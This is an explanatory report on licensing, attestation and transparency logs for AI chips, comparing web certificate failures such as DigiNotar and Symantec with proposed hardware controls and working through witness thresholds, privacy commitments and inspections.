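An intruder on a license issuer's servers could use the genuine key to sign false statements, as DigiNotar's intruder did. How long the damage lasted would depend on the kind of license. With numbered licenses, the intruder could sign several years' supply for a list of chips in one afternoon. The licenses in Petrie's 2024 design have no expiry date, so they would keep working after the issuer expelled the intruder. With licenses based on random numbers, the intruder could answer only requests that chips had already generated, so the supply of false licenses would end when the intruder lost access, provided that the blocks refused very large allowances.

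Random numbers do not help if the intruder copies the private key, because the intruder can then answer new requests indefinitely. The table shows what an intruder could do with each key in these systems.

| Stolen key | What the thief could do | Closest web failure |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's own key | Sign false reports in that chip's name | Theft of one website's key |
| NVIDIA's certificate-signing keys | Certify keys for chips that do not exist, then sign reports with them | DigiNotar |
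| NVIDIA's key for known-good values | Add the hashes of altered firmware to the approved list | No close match |
| NVIDIA's firmware key | Make chips accept altered firmware | A false browser update |
| The license issuer's key | Unlock every chip that accepts it | DigiNotar |

A thief who had only the firmware key would still struggle to pass attestation, because NVIDIA's list would not include the altered firmware's hashes. The same theft would defeat firmware licensing entirely, because the altered firmware could skip the license check. Petrie adds that an attacker might not need to steal the key if they could persuade an employee of the chipmaker to put a backdoor into an official release.

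An attacker with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract its key. NVIDIA's protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to ruin the chip. The attacker would gain one chip's identity, and NVIDIA could revoke the chip's certificate once someone noticed the theft.

Revocation is less certain to work against false certificates for chips that don't exist. If NVIDIA's OCSP service returned "good" for serial numbers NVIDIA had never issued, as DigiNotar's did, a revocation check would not expose the false certificates. NVIDIA should be able to prevent this more easily than DigiNotar could, because it can compare every query with its record of the chips it has made.

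### Approval without proper checks

Symantec's partners could get certificates signed without breaking in, because Symantec's software signed whatever they approved. A license issuer could make the same mistake. Petrie's 2024 design leaves open how the regulator would examine applications. In the simplest version, a chip owner would submit device IDs by email or through a web page, perhaps with the owner's name, the purpose and the location. Somebody has to check those details. An issuer with customers in dozens of countries would be tempted to leave the checking to local distributors or cloud companies, as Symantec left its own checks to CrossCert.

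The license in Petrie's example also has no field identifying who checked the application. The same omission kept browser makers from rejecting only the certificates that CrossCert had approved. A license issuer could fix this by naming the approver in each license or by giving each approver a separate key.

Petrie argues that chipmakers should not decide who gets a license, because they might approve questionable customers to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. Chipmakers could still deliver licenses that a regulator had approved.

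Delegation has already appeared in American legislation. The Chip Security Act, a bill against AI chip smuggling, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept, as one such mechanism, periodic certification by a company headquartered in the United States that all its covered chips are accounted for, provided that the government has found its control over them continuous and secure. Company attestations remained an option in the bill described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Unlike CrossCert, which at least checked other people's applications, these companies would vouch for themselves, so the protection would depend on how thoroughly the government examined a company before accepting its word.

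### How many signatures a chip should need

Petrie's main answer to key theft is to require several independent parties to sign each license. Suppose each of five issuers has an independent 1% chance of losing its key to a thief in a given year. If a chip accepts a license signed by any one of them, the chance that thieves can forge a license that year is about 4.9%. If the chip requires signatures from three of the five, the chance falls to about 0.001%.

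The second figure depends on the assumption that issuers are compromised independently. DigiNotar's eight certificate servers were compromised together because they shared one Windows domain, and five issuers that bought the same licensing software could be too.

However, an issuer can also do harm by refusing to sign, which is a reason to let a single signature suffice. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects many states to reject any system that lets one authority disable chips remotely. Even suspicion of such control can cause trouble. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over claims that its H20 chips could reveal their location or be shut down remotely, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. NVIDIA denied that the chips had backdoors.

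*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that chips could accept a license from any one of several major states. A chip would then stop only if all of them refused, which protects its owner against a hostile government. But this design also recreates the web's weakest-authority problem, because a single lax state could license a chip that all the others had refused.

### An extension signed in secret

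Aarne and Petrie also describe a failure in which nobody steals a key and every signature is genuine. It arises in flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a proposal commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. An extra processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure would monitor an AI chip and could enforce rules agreed on by several states. The states' public keys would go into the processor during assembly. New rules would arrive as firmware updates, each requiring every state's signature.

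An update would expire after a set time, such as three months, so that owners could not keep using old rules. But if the states failed to agree on a replacement, all the chips would lock down, and one state could use that threat to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller number of states, perhaps only one, extend the life of the current firmware.

Suppose three states learn of a new danger and all sign an update with stricter rules. One of them also secretly signs an extension of the old firmware and uses it in some of its own data centers. The chips there keep running under the old rules because they cannot detect that the update exists. The nearest case on the web is WoSign's backdating of certificates, where an authorized signer used its own key to get around a rule.

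Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, which the states could combine. One is to require more signatures for an extension. If k of n states must sign, any k of them can collude to extend the old rules secretly, and any n − k + 1 can block an extension by refusing to sign. Raising k therefore makes secret extensions harder but blackmail easier. With three states and two required signatures, any two states can secretly extend the rules or block an extension.

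Remote attestation is another remedy. Each chip would report its firmware version, and rollback protection would stop an updated chip from returning to the old version. A dishonest state could still claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit, then run them in a secret data center.

The remaining idea is to keep each state's signing key in its own flexHEG processor, which would give every signature a serial number or time stamp and would never sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. However, the absence of a signature doesn't prove that an update was never signed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, think that proving this would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key. Backup copies, which protect the state against losing its key, would add to those devices.

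### Keys that nobody can remove

Chrome can remove a root certificate from most running browsers within about a day. By contrast, Petrie's 2025 design fixes the issuer's public key in read-only memory when the chip is made, so that nobody can change it by accident or on purpose. If a thief copies the matching private key, nobody can make those chips reject signatures made with it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which limits how many one theft can unlock. The thief could still unlock the chips in the affected batch for as long as they worked.

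Firmware is easier to change, but only if the chip's owner installs the update. A browser update that rejects DigiNotar's certificates makes users safer, whereas someone using a forged license on a smuggled chip has a reason to keep the old key. Petrie and Aarne propose licenses that state a minimum firmware version, so that a chip with older firmware would stop working. This would force ordinary updates, but a thief who can sign licenses can also write an old version number into them. Firmware with its own expiry date would solve this problem if it were signed with a different key from the licenses.

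An issuer could also lose its key, and chips that accept only that key would then stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several locations, each of which has to be protected against theft.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a new security feature to all leading AI chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Replacing the hardware would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years, whereas Chrome had stopped trusting Symantec's certificates 21 months after the report that started the investigation. Ansari points out that the same problem arises if cryptographers abandon an algorithm built into a chip.

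Verifiers would also find it hard to manage without NVIDIA. Symantec's customers could get new certificates from DigiCert for their existing websites. The owner of an H100 cannot simply get a new chip identity from another company, because NVIDIA is the one that knows which keys it put into which chips. A verifier that had recorded the keys of individual chips before a failure could keep accepting them, but it would still need NVIDIA's firmware and lists of known-good values.

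Buying different chips would also be slow. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at the more advanced manufacturing levels in 2023. Symantec's 30% share of the certificate market was enough for it to secure months of negotiation, and a regulator that threatened to reject all NVIDIA's attestations would have even less leverage.

### Few issuers, known buyers and physical inspection

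Licensing chips has some advantages over certifying websites. Mozilla's root store contains well over a hundred certificates, while a licensing system could start with one issuer or a handful. Most AI chips belong to large companies, according to Petrie, so an issuer could know nearly all its customers and compare the licenses it had signed with a list of their chips. Certificate authorities can't make the same comparison because they have no complete list of the world's legitimate websites.

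Chips are also physical objects, so inspectors can count them. If they found chips missing from a data center, the regulator could stop licensing those chips, and whoever had them could use them only until their allowances ran out. Ansari considers on-site inspection possible with today's methods, but it takes a lot of labor and cannot show what happens between visits.

The value of an audit visit depends on surprise. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version of the bill passed by a House committee in March 2026 mentions only "periodic" audits, which would give a dishonest operator time to move things. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. DigiNotar passed its audits, but Dutch certificate authorities always knew when their auditors were coming.

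Inspectors could also test chips before use. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart or otherwise examining about one in every 1,000 finished flexHEG devices. If a saboteur has altered n devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 1% for 10 altered devices, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. Sampling therefore suits the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, which is the threat Petrie's off-switch is meant to address. It would do little against someone who needed only a few altered devices, for example to copy a powerful AI model out of a protected system.

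Ansari argues that regulators should not wait for tamper-proof hardware. It may be enough for tampering to leave visible traces, as in nuclear inspections. That standard is more realistic, but it works only if inspectors return to check and a government is prepared to act on what they find.

### What exists in 2026

Petrie estimated in 2024 that developers could produce a proof of concept for firmware licensing in three months and a sturdier version in six. The H100 appeared to have the necessary security features, but only NVIDIA could deliver the firmware because the chips accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. In 2026, Ansari judged that most of these schemes were still some way from being ready to use.

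| Scheme | State of development | Ansari's rating for use by regulators |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's attestation | On sale | Needs research and development |
| Offline licensing | Published designs | Needs research and development, though existing chip security offers a near-term start |
| Embedded off-switches | Published design | Needs research and development |
| flexHEG | Published designs and a prototype that measures power use | Needs research and development |
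| Approval of training runs by several parties | No prototype | Speculative |
| Inspection of data centers | Available | Deployable now |

NVIDIA's attestation gets a low rating, even though it is commercially available, because NVIDIA built it to protect customers' data in the cloud. A regulator would need it to withstand an owner who has physical possession of the chip and wants to deceive the regulator. It would also have to cover the hundreds or thousands of chips in a large training run, which the versions Ansari reviewed could not do.

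The Chip Security Act concerns the location of chips and does not require a license to run them. It was not yet law on December 4, 2026. It had been one of three chip bills considered for the annual defense bill, and Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three such bills.

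## Logging AI chip licenses and attestations: proposals and limits, 2024 to 2026

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete design for a public log of AI chip licenses, or of the reports in which chips attest to their hardware and software. Existing proposals include registers of chips, tables of chip keys, and records of what chips have computed. One directly borrows the method of Certificate Transparency, but it covers the manufacture of chips, not permission to run them.

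### Proposals for chip records

In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya proposes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's AI chips, arrange the chips' identifiers in a Merkle tree and publish a new root hash after each batch. During production, chipmakers commonly burn an identifier into fuses on each chip, which encodes the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. The proposal assumes that TSMC has kept a list of these identifiers. The list would stay secret, though TSMC could show the identifiers to cleared inspectors if needed.

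Publishing the root hash is meant to protect the list from insiders. In December 2025, American authorities shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips to China. An employee who helped such smugglers could delete the diverted chips from TSMC's database, as somebody deleted records of false certificates at DigiNotar. If the root hash were already public, the altered list would no longer match it. According to nacicankaya, a hash published now would also be more convincing than one published during a dispute, when people might suspect that a government had pressured TSMC.

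Other proposals would record more, but fewer people could check the record. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that an international body register AI chips, data centers, chip factories and some chipmaking equipment. Inspectors would visit at random to confirm that the registered owners still had their chips. FlexHEG devices, the scheme's tamper-resistant hardware, could also record when they were switched on and off. Owners would have to explain any periods when a device was off, because someone might switch it off before tampering with it.

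Petrie and Aarne's companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), comes closer to a public record. A flexHEG device must know which public keys belong to other genuine devices. NVIDIA already supports a local table of keys for checking chips that have no network connection. For international use, each party that watches the production line would publish its own table, and outsiders could compare them. Another option would require chips to ask an outside authority for permission before exchanging data as a cluster, which would give that authority a record of every cluster.

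Some researchers would also record how chips are used. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip keep traces of its activity for later inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers registers in which data center operators list their workloads. Ansari cites a framework by Ramiah and colleagues that combines offline licenses with a chip registry.

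### A license log built from published parts

The license log described here is an assembly of parts that engineers have published for other purposes. Nobody has built it for AI chips.

*RFC 9943*, a standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, provides the general structure for logging signed statements in any supply chain. A chip license is such a statement. IETF's *RFC 9942* specifies receipts that can carry inclusion and consistency proofs. *tlog witness* describes how a log obtains signatures from witnesses, and *tlog cosignature* describes what those signatures mean. Together, these specifications make it possible to check an entry offline.

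A license would pass through the system as follows:

1. The issuer approves an application and signs a license. The license contains the chip's ID, the chip's latest random number or a serial number, an expiry date or an allowance of work, and the name of whoever checked the application.
2. The issuer sends the license to the log. The log checks the signature against its list of accepted issuers, adds the license to its tree and signs a new tree head.
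3. The log sends the tree head and a consistency proof to the witnesses, which check them and return countersignatures with the time.
4. The log gives the issuer a bundle that contains the license's position, the hashes of the inclusion proof, the tree head and the countersignatures. A software library called *proof* (2026) already defines a similar bundle.
5. The chip's owner delivers the license and the bundle to the chip. Any channel will do, including a cable that carries data only one way into an isolated network.
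6. The chip checks the issuer's signature and its own ID. It then computes the root from the inclusion proof and checks the log's signature and a minimum number of countersignatures. If anything is missing or wrong, it refuses the license.
7. Monitors download the new entries and look for licenses that should not exist.

The issuer would have to log every license because the chip would refuse unlogged ones. *RFC 9162*, the IETF's newer version of the Certificate Transparency specification, similarly relies on browsers refusing unlogged certificates to make certificate authorities log them.

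Browsers accept a log's promise to publish a certificate, but a chip can require proof that its license was logged, because a monthly license can wait a minute for the log and the witnesses. A dishonest log could still add an entry and refuse to release it, since witnesses check only hashes, not the entries. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) discusses uncooperative certificate logs of this kind. Monitors would notice the gap because they try to fetch every entry. They would not know which chip the missing license unlocked, but they would have good reason to stop trusting the log.

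An intruder with the issuer's key could still sign a false license, log it and use it to run a chip, but the issuer could find the false license by comparing the log with its own records. To hide the license, the intruder would also need control of the log and help from some of the witnesses.

Firmware or a separate security processor could easily check hashes and several signatures. This would be harder for the thousands of small security blocks in Petrie's embedded off-switch, each of which, by Ansari's account, has fewer than 40,000 transistors. Every block would need room for the log's and witnesses' keys, and every block produces its own random number that must be licensed. The separate signing service that Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest for simple devices could check the log for the blocks, but it would add another key to protect.

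### A million chips on monthly licenses

If a million chips each needed a new license every 30 days, they would use about 12.2 million licenses a year (1,000,000 × 365 / 30). The web's certificate logs gained more entries than that every day in 2022.

An inclusion proof for a log of 12.2 million entries needs at most 24 hashes, because 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 768 bytes. After ten years the log would hold about 122 million licenses, and a proof would need 27 hashes.

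Many common signatures take 64 bytes, so the signatures of the log and four witnesses would add 320 bytes, bringing the bundle to little more than a kilobyte. Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that quantum computers could not break. These can take several kilobytes each but would still be easy to store and send.

Eskandarian and colleagues offer a way to shrink the log further. They wanted certificates that last only a day or so but feared that logging each one would overwhelm the logs, so they proposed a single entry containing the root of a Merkle tree of many such certificates. An issuer could likewise log one root per chip per year, covering all the monthly licenses it might release, and cut the number of entries to a million. But monitors could then no longer tell which of those licenses the issuer had released. A thief who copied the whole set would also have up to a year's worth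 of already logged licenses for each chip.

At this scale, an outage would be a bigger problem than the cost. If owners renewed their licenses ten days early, the log would have ten days to recover from a failure. Petrie's off-switch doesn't allow this margin, because a chip's allowance returns to zero when it loses power. After a power cut, every chip in a data center would need a new logged license before it could work again. Chips should therefore accept more than one log, or a failure like that of DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log would stop them all.

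### How many witnesses to require

A split view succeeds only if the tree head shown to the chip and the conflicting one shown to monitors each have enough witness countersignatures to be accepted. An honest witness will sign only one of them, but a dishonest witness can sign both.

If a log has five witnesses and requires three signatures, its operator needs only one dishonest witness to get two different heads signed. The operator shows the first head to two honest witnesses and the second to the other two. The dishonest witness signs both, so each head has three signatures. If the log requires four signatures, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses to sign both heads, and each of the two honest witnesses signs a different one.

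If k of n witnesses must sign, a dishonest log operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses to create a split view. If k is half of n or less, the operator can do it without any dishonest witnesses. Raising k makes licensing easier to block, because n − k + 1 witnesses can stop every new license by refusing to sign or going offline.

| Witnesses | Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Missing witnesses that would block new licenses |
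|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

If rival states ran the witnesses, any two could threaten to stop everyone's chips by withholding their signatures, because the rule requires four of five. Aarne and Petrie found the same danger in requiring several states to sign an extension of old firmware. Requiring five signatures from seven witnesses would give the same protection against a split view, and stopping the system would take three witnesses instead of two.

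A witness has less room to exert political pressure than a state that approves licenses. It signs the head of the whole tree, so it cannot block one country's licenses while letting others through. It does not judge who deserves a license, and anyone can check its work from the hashes, so a refusal to sign a consistent tree would be hard to justify on technical grounds.

As with license issuers, the arithmetic fails if one intruder can compromise several witnesses at once.

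### One batch an hour from each site

Attestation reports are far more numerous than licenses. If each of a million chips reported every hour, the log would gain about 278 entries a second. That is technically feasible, since the prototype Code Transparency Service recorded 1,550 statements a second in 2023. But every monitor would have to fetch 24 million entries a day, more than the web's certificate logs were gaining daily in 2022, and small monitors already struggle to keep up with those logs.

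A data center could instead build a Merkle tree of its own reports every hour and log only the root. *Composable Attestation* (2026) uses Merkle trees in this way to combine many attestations into one proof, and it sorts the entries so that their arrival order doesn't matter. If the million chips were spread evenly over 100 sites, the public log would gain only 876,000 entries a year. Monitors would not have to download the reports, which would stay private. Proofs would be no shorter, however. Proving that one chip's report was in the record would take up to 14 hashes for the site's tree and 20 for the public log, the same total of 34 as for a single log of 8.76 billion entries.

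However, a root hash doesn't reveal what is in the batch. The operator could log the root of a tree of meaningless data, or lose the reports and be unable to produce them later. A verifier would therefore have to demand a random sample of reports. Each site in this example produces 240,000 reports a day. If 1% of them were missing or faulty and the verifier asked for 100 at random each day, the chance of finding at least one bad report would be about 63% on the first day and 99.9% within a week. The operator must not learn which reports the verifier will choose until the root is public.

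### Keeping the size of a fleet secret

A plain license log would show competitors how many chips a company had and how fast it was expanding. It could show the same about a government's military computing. Owners would resist such a log, and some states would probably refuse to take part.

Replacing each chip's ID with its hash would not be enough to hide the ID. Eskandarian and colleagues explain that domain names are predictable enough for an attacker to hash a long list of likely names and look for matches. Chip IDs would be just as easy to guess if they followed the usual production format. An attacker who suspected 10,000 lots of 25 wafers, with 60 chips on each wafer, would have to try only 15 million IDs, which an ordinary computer can hash in seconds. TSMC's proposed tree would have the same weakness whenever an inclusion proof disclosed the hash of a neighboring chip's entry.

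The remedy is a cryptographic commitment. In its simplest form, the owner picks a long random number, joins it to the ID and hashes the two together. Nobody can guess the ID without the random number, and the owner cannot later claim that the hash stood for a different chip. Eskandarian and colleagues designed a system of this kind for companies that want to hide the names of their internal websites. Applied to chips, it would work like this:

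1. The owner sends the issuer the chip's ID, the random number and the commitment.
2. The issuer confirms that they match, then logs a license that contains only the commitment.
3. The chip receives the ID and the random number along with the license. It checks that the ID is its own and that the commitment matches the log entry.
4. An inspector who finds the chip in a rack can ask the owner for the random number and look up the license.

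A monitor can still count entries it cannot read. In a scheme by Eskandarian and colleagues, a company tells its monitor how many private names it has registered, so a surplus in the log reveals a false certificate. Similarly, if a regulator knew that a company owned 40,000 chips and the log contained 40,100 licenses in its name for June, the regulator would need an explanation for the extra 100.

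Monitors can count a company's chips only if each log entry names the company, which also shows everyone the size of its fleet. Without names, monitors could check only a national or global total, in which 100 smuggled chips could take the place of 100 that had broken down. The random number that identifies a chip in the log involves a similar tradeoff. Changing it every month hides the chip's history but prevents monitors from seeing that one chip has received two licenses. Keeping it the same lets monitors spot duplicates but also makes every renewal visible.

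Someone could report that a log left out an entry without making the entry public. Eskandarian and colleagues devised a way to prove that a log has left out a certificate it promised to include, without revealing which one. In their prototype, each proof took up about 333 kB, and a laptop needed five seconds to create one and just over two to check it. A license log would need this technique only if it promised to include entries before adding them, as older certificate logs do.

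The web never settled on a way to hide names in its logs. In January 2017, Stradling and Messeri's *CT Domain Label Redaction* proposed leaving out the private parts of domain names, because monitors mainly need the registered domain. Eskandarian and colleagues reported later that year that the draft of the next Certificate Transparency specification still contained no solution. Browser makers could eventually insist on full publication because site owners had no alternative. A state that makes or buys chips on a large scale could more easily refuse, so a license log would probably have to offer secrecy from the start.

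### Who would look for improper licenses

The owner of a chip with an improper license will not report it, so regulators, rival states and perhaps competing companies would have to search for such licenses.

They have a motive, but unlike a website's owner, they cannot recognize a false entry at a glance. A license for chip 48,213 looks the same whether the chip is in an approved data center or a smuggler's warehouse. To judge the license, a monitor needs other records, such as chip ownership lists, reports of stolen or broken chips, and inspection results. It could then search automatically for licenses issued to scrapped chips, or for an approver who suddenly signs many more licenses than usual.

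Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to do much of this work by watching for unexplained buildings on satellite images, front companies, and AI researchers whose behavior changes as if they had joined a secret project. Agencies have similarly helped nuclear inspectors by identifying undeclared sites. A license log would give agencies a fixed public record to compare with what they learn, though an agency might prefer to keep a discovery secret to protect its source.

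Rivals could also make false accusations. If the log entries are commitments, an accused owner has to reveal the random numbers to somebody to disprove the accusation, so a hostile state could accuse owners to learn where their chips are. A neutral inspector who reads the details and publishes only a verdict would reduce that problem, but everyone would have to trust the inspector, though only in disputed cases.

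Web certificate monitors have received too many harmless alerts, which is one reason Cloudflare missed twelve certificates for its own address. A license log would have far fewer entries and only a few issuers, so it should be easier to read, provided someone is assigned and funded to read it.

### Chips that cannot see the latest log

A chip in an isolated data center cannot fetch the log's newest tree head, but an older one is enough for checking a license. Later versions of the tree must contain everything in earlier ones, so a license in any properly countersigned tree is also visible to the monitors.

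The chip would still be unable to detect that the issuer had withdrawn its license or that stricter rules had come into force. This could last only until the license expired, which is at most 30 days with monthly licenses. Shorter licenses bring new rules to chips faster but make more work for operators. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses the same trade-off for firmware updates.

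If chips refused unlogged extensions, a log would also expose a state that tried to secretly extend the life of old firmware after all the states had agreed on stricter rules. That state's chips would still run under the old rules until the extension expired, which could take three months, but the other states could respond in the meantime.

Monitors with a complete copy of the log could prove that a state had never signed an extension without collecting the evidence that Petrie and Aarne describe from every key-holding device. They could confirm that the log contained no extension, and an unlogged signature would be useless on any chip that enforced the logging rule.

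The log records when an issuer signs a license, which can be long before a chip uses it. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) warns that owners could save up licenses in case the regulator stopped issuing them. It suggests that regulators should demand attested evidence that a chip has used its old licenses before granting more. Expiry dates would also prevent hoarding if the chip had a clock its owner could not turn back.

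A chip may outlast some of the log's keys, because witnesses will close down and thieves may steal their keys. *Protecting the Integrity of IoT Sensor Data and Firmware* (2022) describes a way to replace keys on meters that start with a single key fixed in read-only memory. Each time the membership of the controlling group changes, enough of the old members sign the group's new key. The meter follows this chain of signatures from the fixed key to the current one. A chip could follow a similar chain, but its owner might withhold the newest link to keep using a stolen key. Licenses would have to come with the whole chain, and the chip would have to remember the latest key it had seen.

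### The company that writes the firmware

NVIDIA signs the firmware that would enforce the logging rule on its chips, so the company or a rogue employee could release a version that accepts unlogged licenses. A firmware log would not by itself stop a chip from running that version, because the altered firmware could also skip the check that firmware has been logged.

Remote attestation is a partial solution, as it is for cloud software. A regulator could require the firmware hash in the chip's report to appear in a public log, and reviewers with the source code could then look for a backdoor. This does not work if the chip's owner sends no reports.

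The chipmaker also supplies the measuring hardware, known as the root of trust. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* recommends open-source designs for it, so that verifiers who distrust the chipmaker can look for backdoors. According to the paper, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD had agreed to integrate one such design, Caliptra, into their chips. That agreement makes the recommendation more practical, but an open design does not prove that the factory built the chip to match it.

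Aarne and Petrie consider two security processors, each designed and made by a different bloc of states. The device would lock down if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in only one would not be enough to compromise the device. They think doubling the overhead, for example from 5% to 10% of the cost, might be acceptable. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs, and physical defenses are harder to verify than code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the security problems of on-chip verification as severe and unsolved.

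The objection therefore applies to existing chips. On an H100, a logging rule would protect against a careless or compromised license issuer, but everyone would still depend on NVIDIA.

### False reports and unregistered chips

A log preserves false entries as faithfully as true ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a register in which data center operators describe their workloads in general terms. It concludes that an operator could probably fake both the register and the matching high-level measurements, because nobody reruns the workloads. A large training run could also appear as several small ones.

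Logging prevents the operator from altering its account later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a stronger use of this property, in which a chip's security hardware would hash the contents of its memory at random moments and store the hashes. During an audit, the developer would have to produce memory contents that matched the hashes, along with code and data that explained how the chip got from one state to the next. The report also suggests reexamining old records as detection software improves, so that anyone considering cheating would have to worry about methods that don't exist yet. These audits could expose sensitive work and would take skilled engineers a lot of time. The developer might agree to release the records only after a delay or an incident.

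Unregistered chips leave no log entries. These include chips made before the licensing rule, which would run without a license, and any made in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore prioritizes the less technical job of finding chip factories, and perhaps older computing clusters, by means such as satellite images.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records. They expect good coverage because relatively few companies hold most AI chips, in a limited number of large data centers. They do not expect the census to prove that no government has a secret data center. They would probably exempt gaming chips because they think anyone who bought enough for a large cluster would attract attention.

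TSMC's list would help with the census. If it showed three million chips and owners had accounted for 2.7 million, inspectors would know that the other 300,000 were broken, in storage or missing. The list could be false from the start, but nacicankaya considers this worry contrived, because somebody would have had to hide the chips before governments had much reason to hide them. That is a fair answer for chips TSMC has already made, but it is weaker for future batches because everyone would know by then what the list was for.

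Large secret data centers also give off heat and use a lot of electricity. Ansari reports that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared sites and that power use gives a rough estimate of the computing inside. But power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for this method.

### Logging compared with several signatures

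The main alternative to a log is to require several issuers to sign each license. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a few lines of code that do this check for firmware updates. The device goes through the signatures, skips unknown and repeated signers, and accepts the update once it has counted enough valid signatures. A chip could use the same routine for licenses. It would need much the same routine to count a log's witnesses, so a chip that can check a witnessed log can also check several issuers.

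| Failure | Three of five issuers must sign | One issuer signs and a witnessed log records the license |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies one issuer's key | Chips reject the false license | The license works until it expires, but it is public |
| An issuer cheats on purpose | It needs two partners, and together they can keep the license secret | It needs no partners, but it cannot keep the license secret without the log and some witnesses |
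| Staff approve an application without checking it | The other issuers may catch the mistake, or may rely on the same poor check | Outsiders may catch it, if the entry tells them enough |
| Issuers refuse to sign | Three refusals stop all licenses | One refusal stops all licenses |

Requiring several signatures can stop a false license before any chip uses it, whereas a log only reveals the license afterward. This difference matters more for chips than for websites, because a browser maker can quickly block a false certificate, but nobody can recall a license from an offline chip. If monitors took two days to find an improper 30-day license, the chip's owner could keep using the chip for another 28 days.

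But signers can collude, or grow careless as Symantec's partners did, and without a log nobody outside the group would know. If a regulator could use only one of the two protections, requiring several signatures would be better against theft, while a log would be better against an issuer that outsiders do not trust. A licensing system should probably use both, since they address different failures and the data for both would fit in a few kilobytes.

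The meter scheme in *Protecting the Integrity of IoT Sensor Data and Firmware* combines a ledger with joint signatures. The manufacturer posts the hash of new firmware to a ledger shared by a consortium. A waiting period follows, and the design includes a function for vetoing the firmware. The manufacturer then asks at least 2f + 1 other members to sign the hash jointly, where f conventionally stands for the number of faulty members a group can tolerate. The meter checks only this joint signature before it starts the new firmware, so it does not need to read the ledger.

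For chip licenses, a three-day wait between logging and signing would give monitors time to object before a false license could work. The chip would not need to check an inclusion proof or any witnesses, so the scheme would suit small circuits. But it would rely on the signers to check the log and observe the wait, and enough colluding signers could skip both. Requiring the inclusion proof as well would prevent this.

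Owners would have to apply for renewals at least three days early, which is easy with monthly licenses. The delay would be impractical for a chip that needs a new license every time it loses power.
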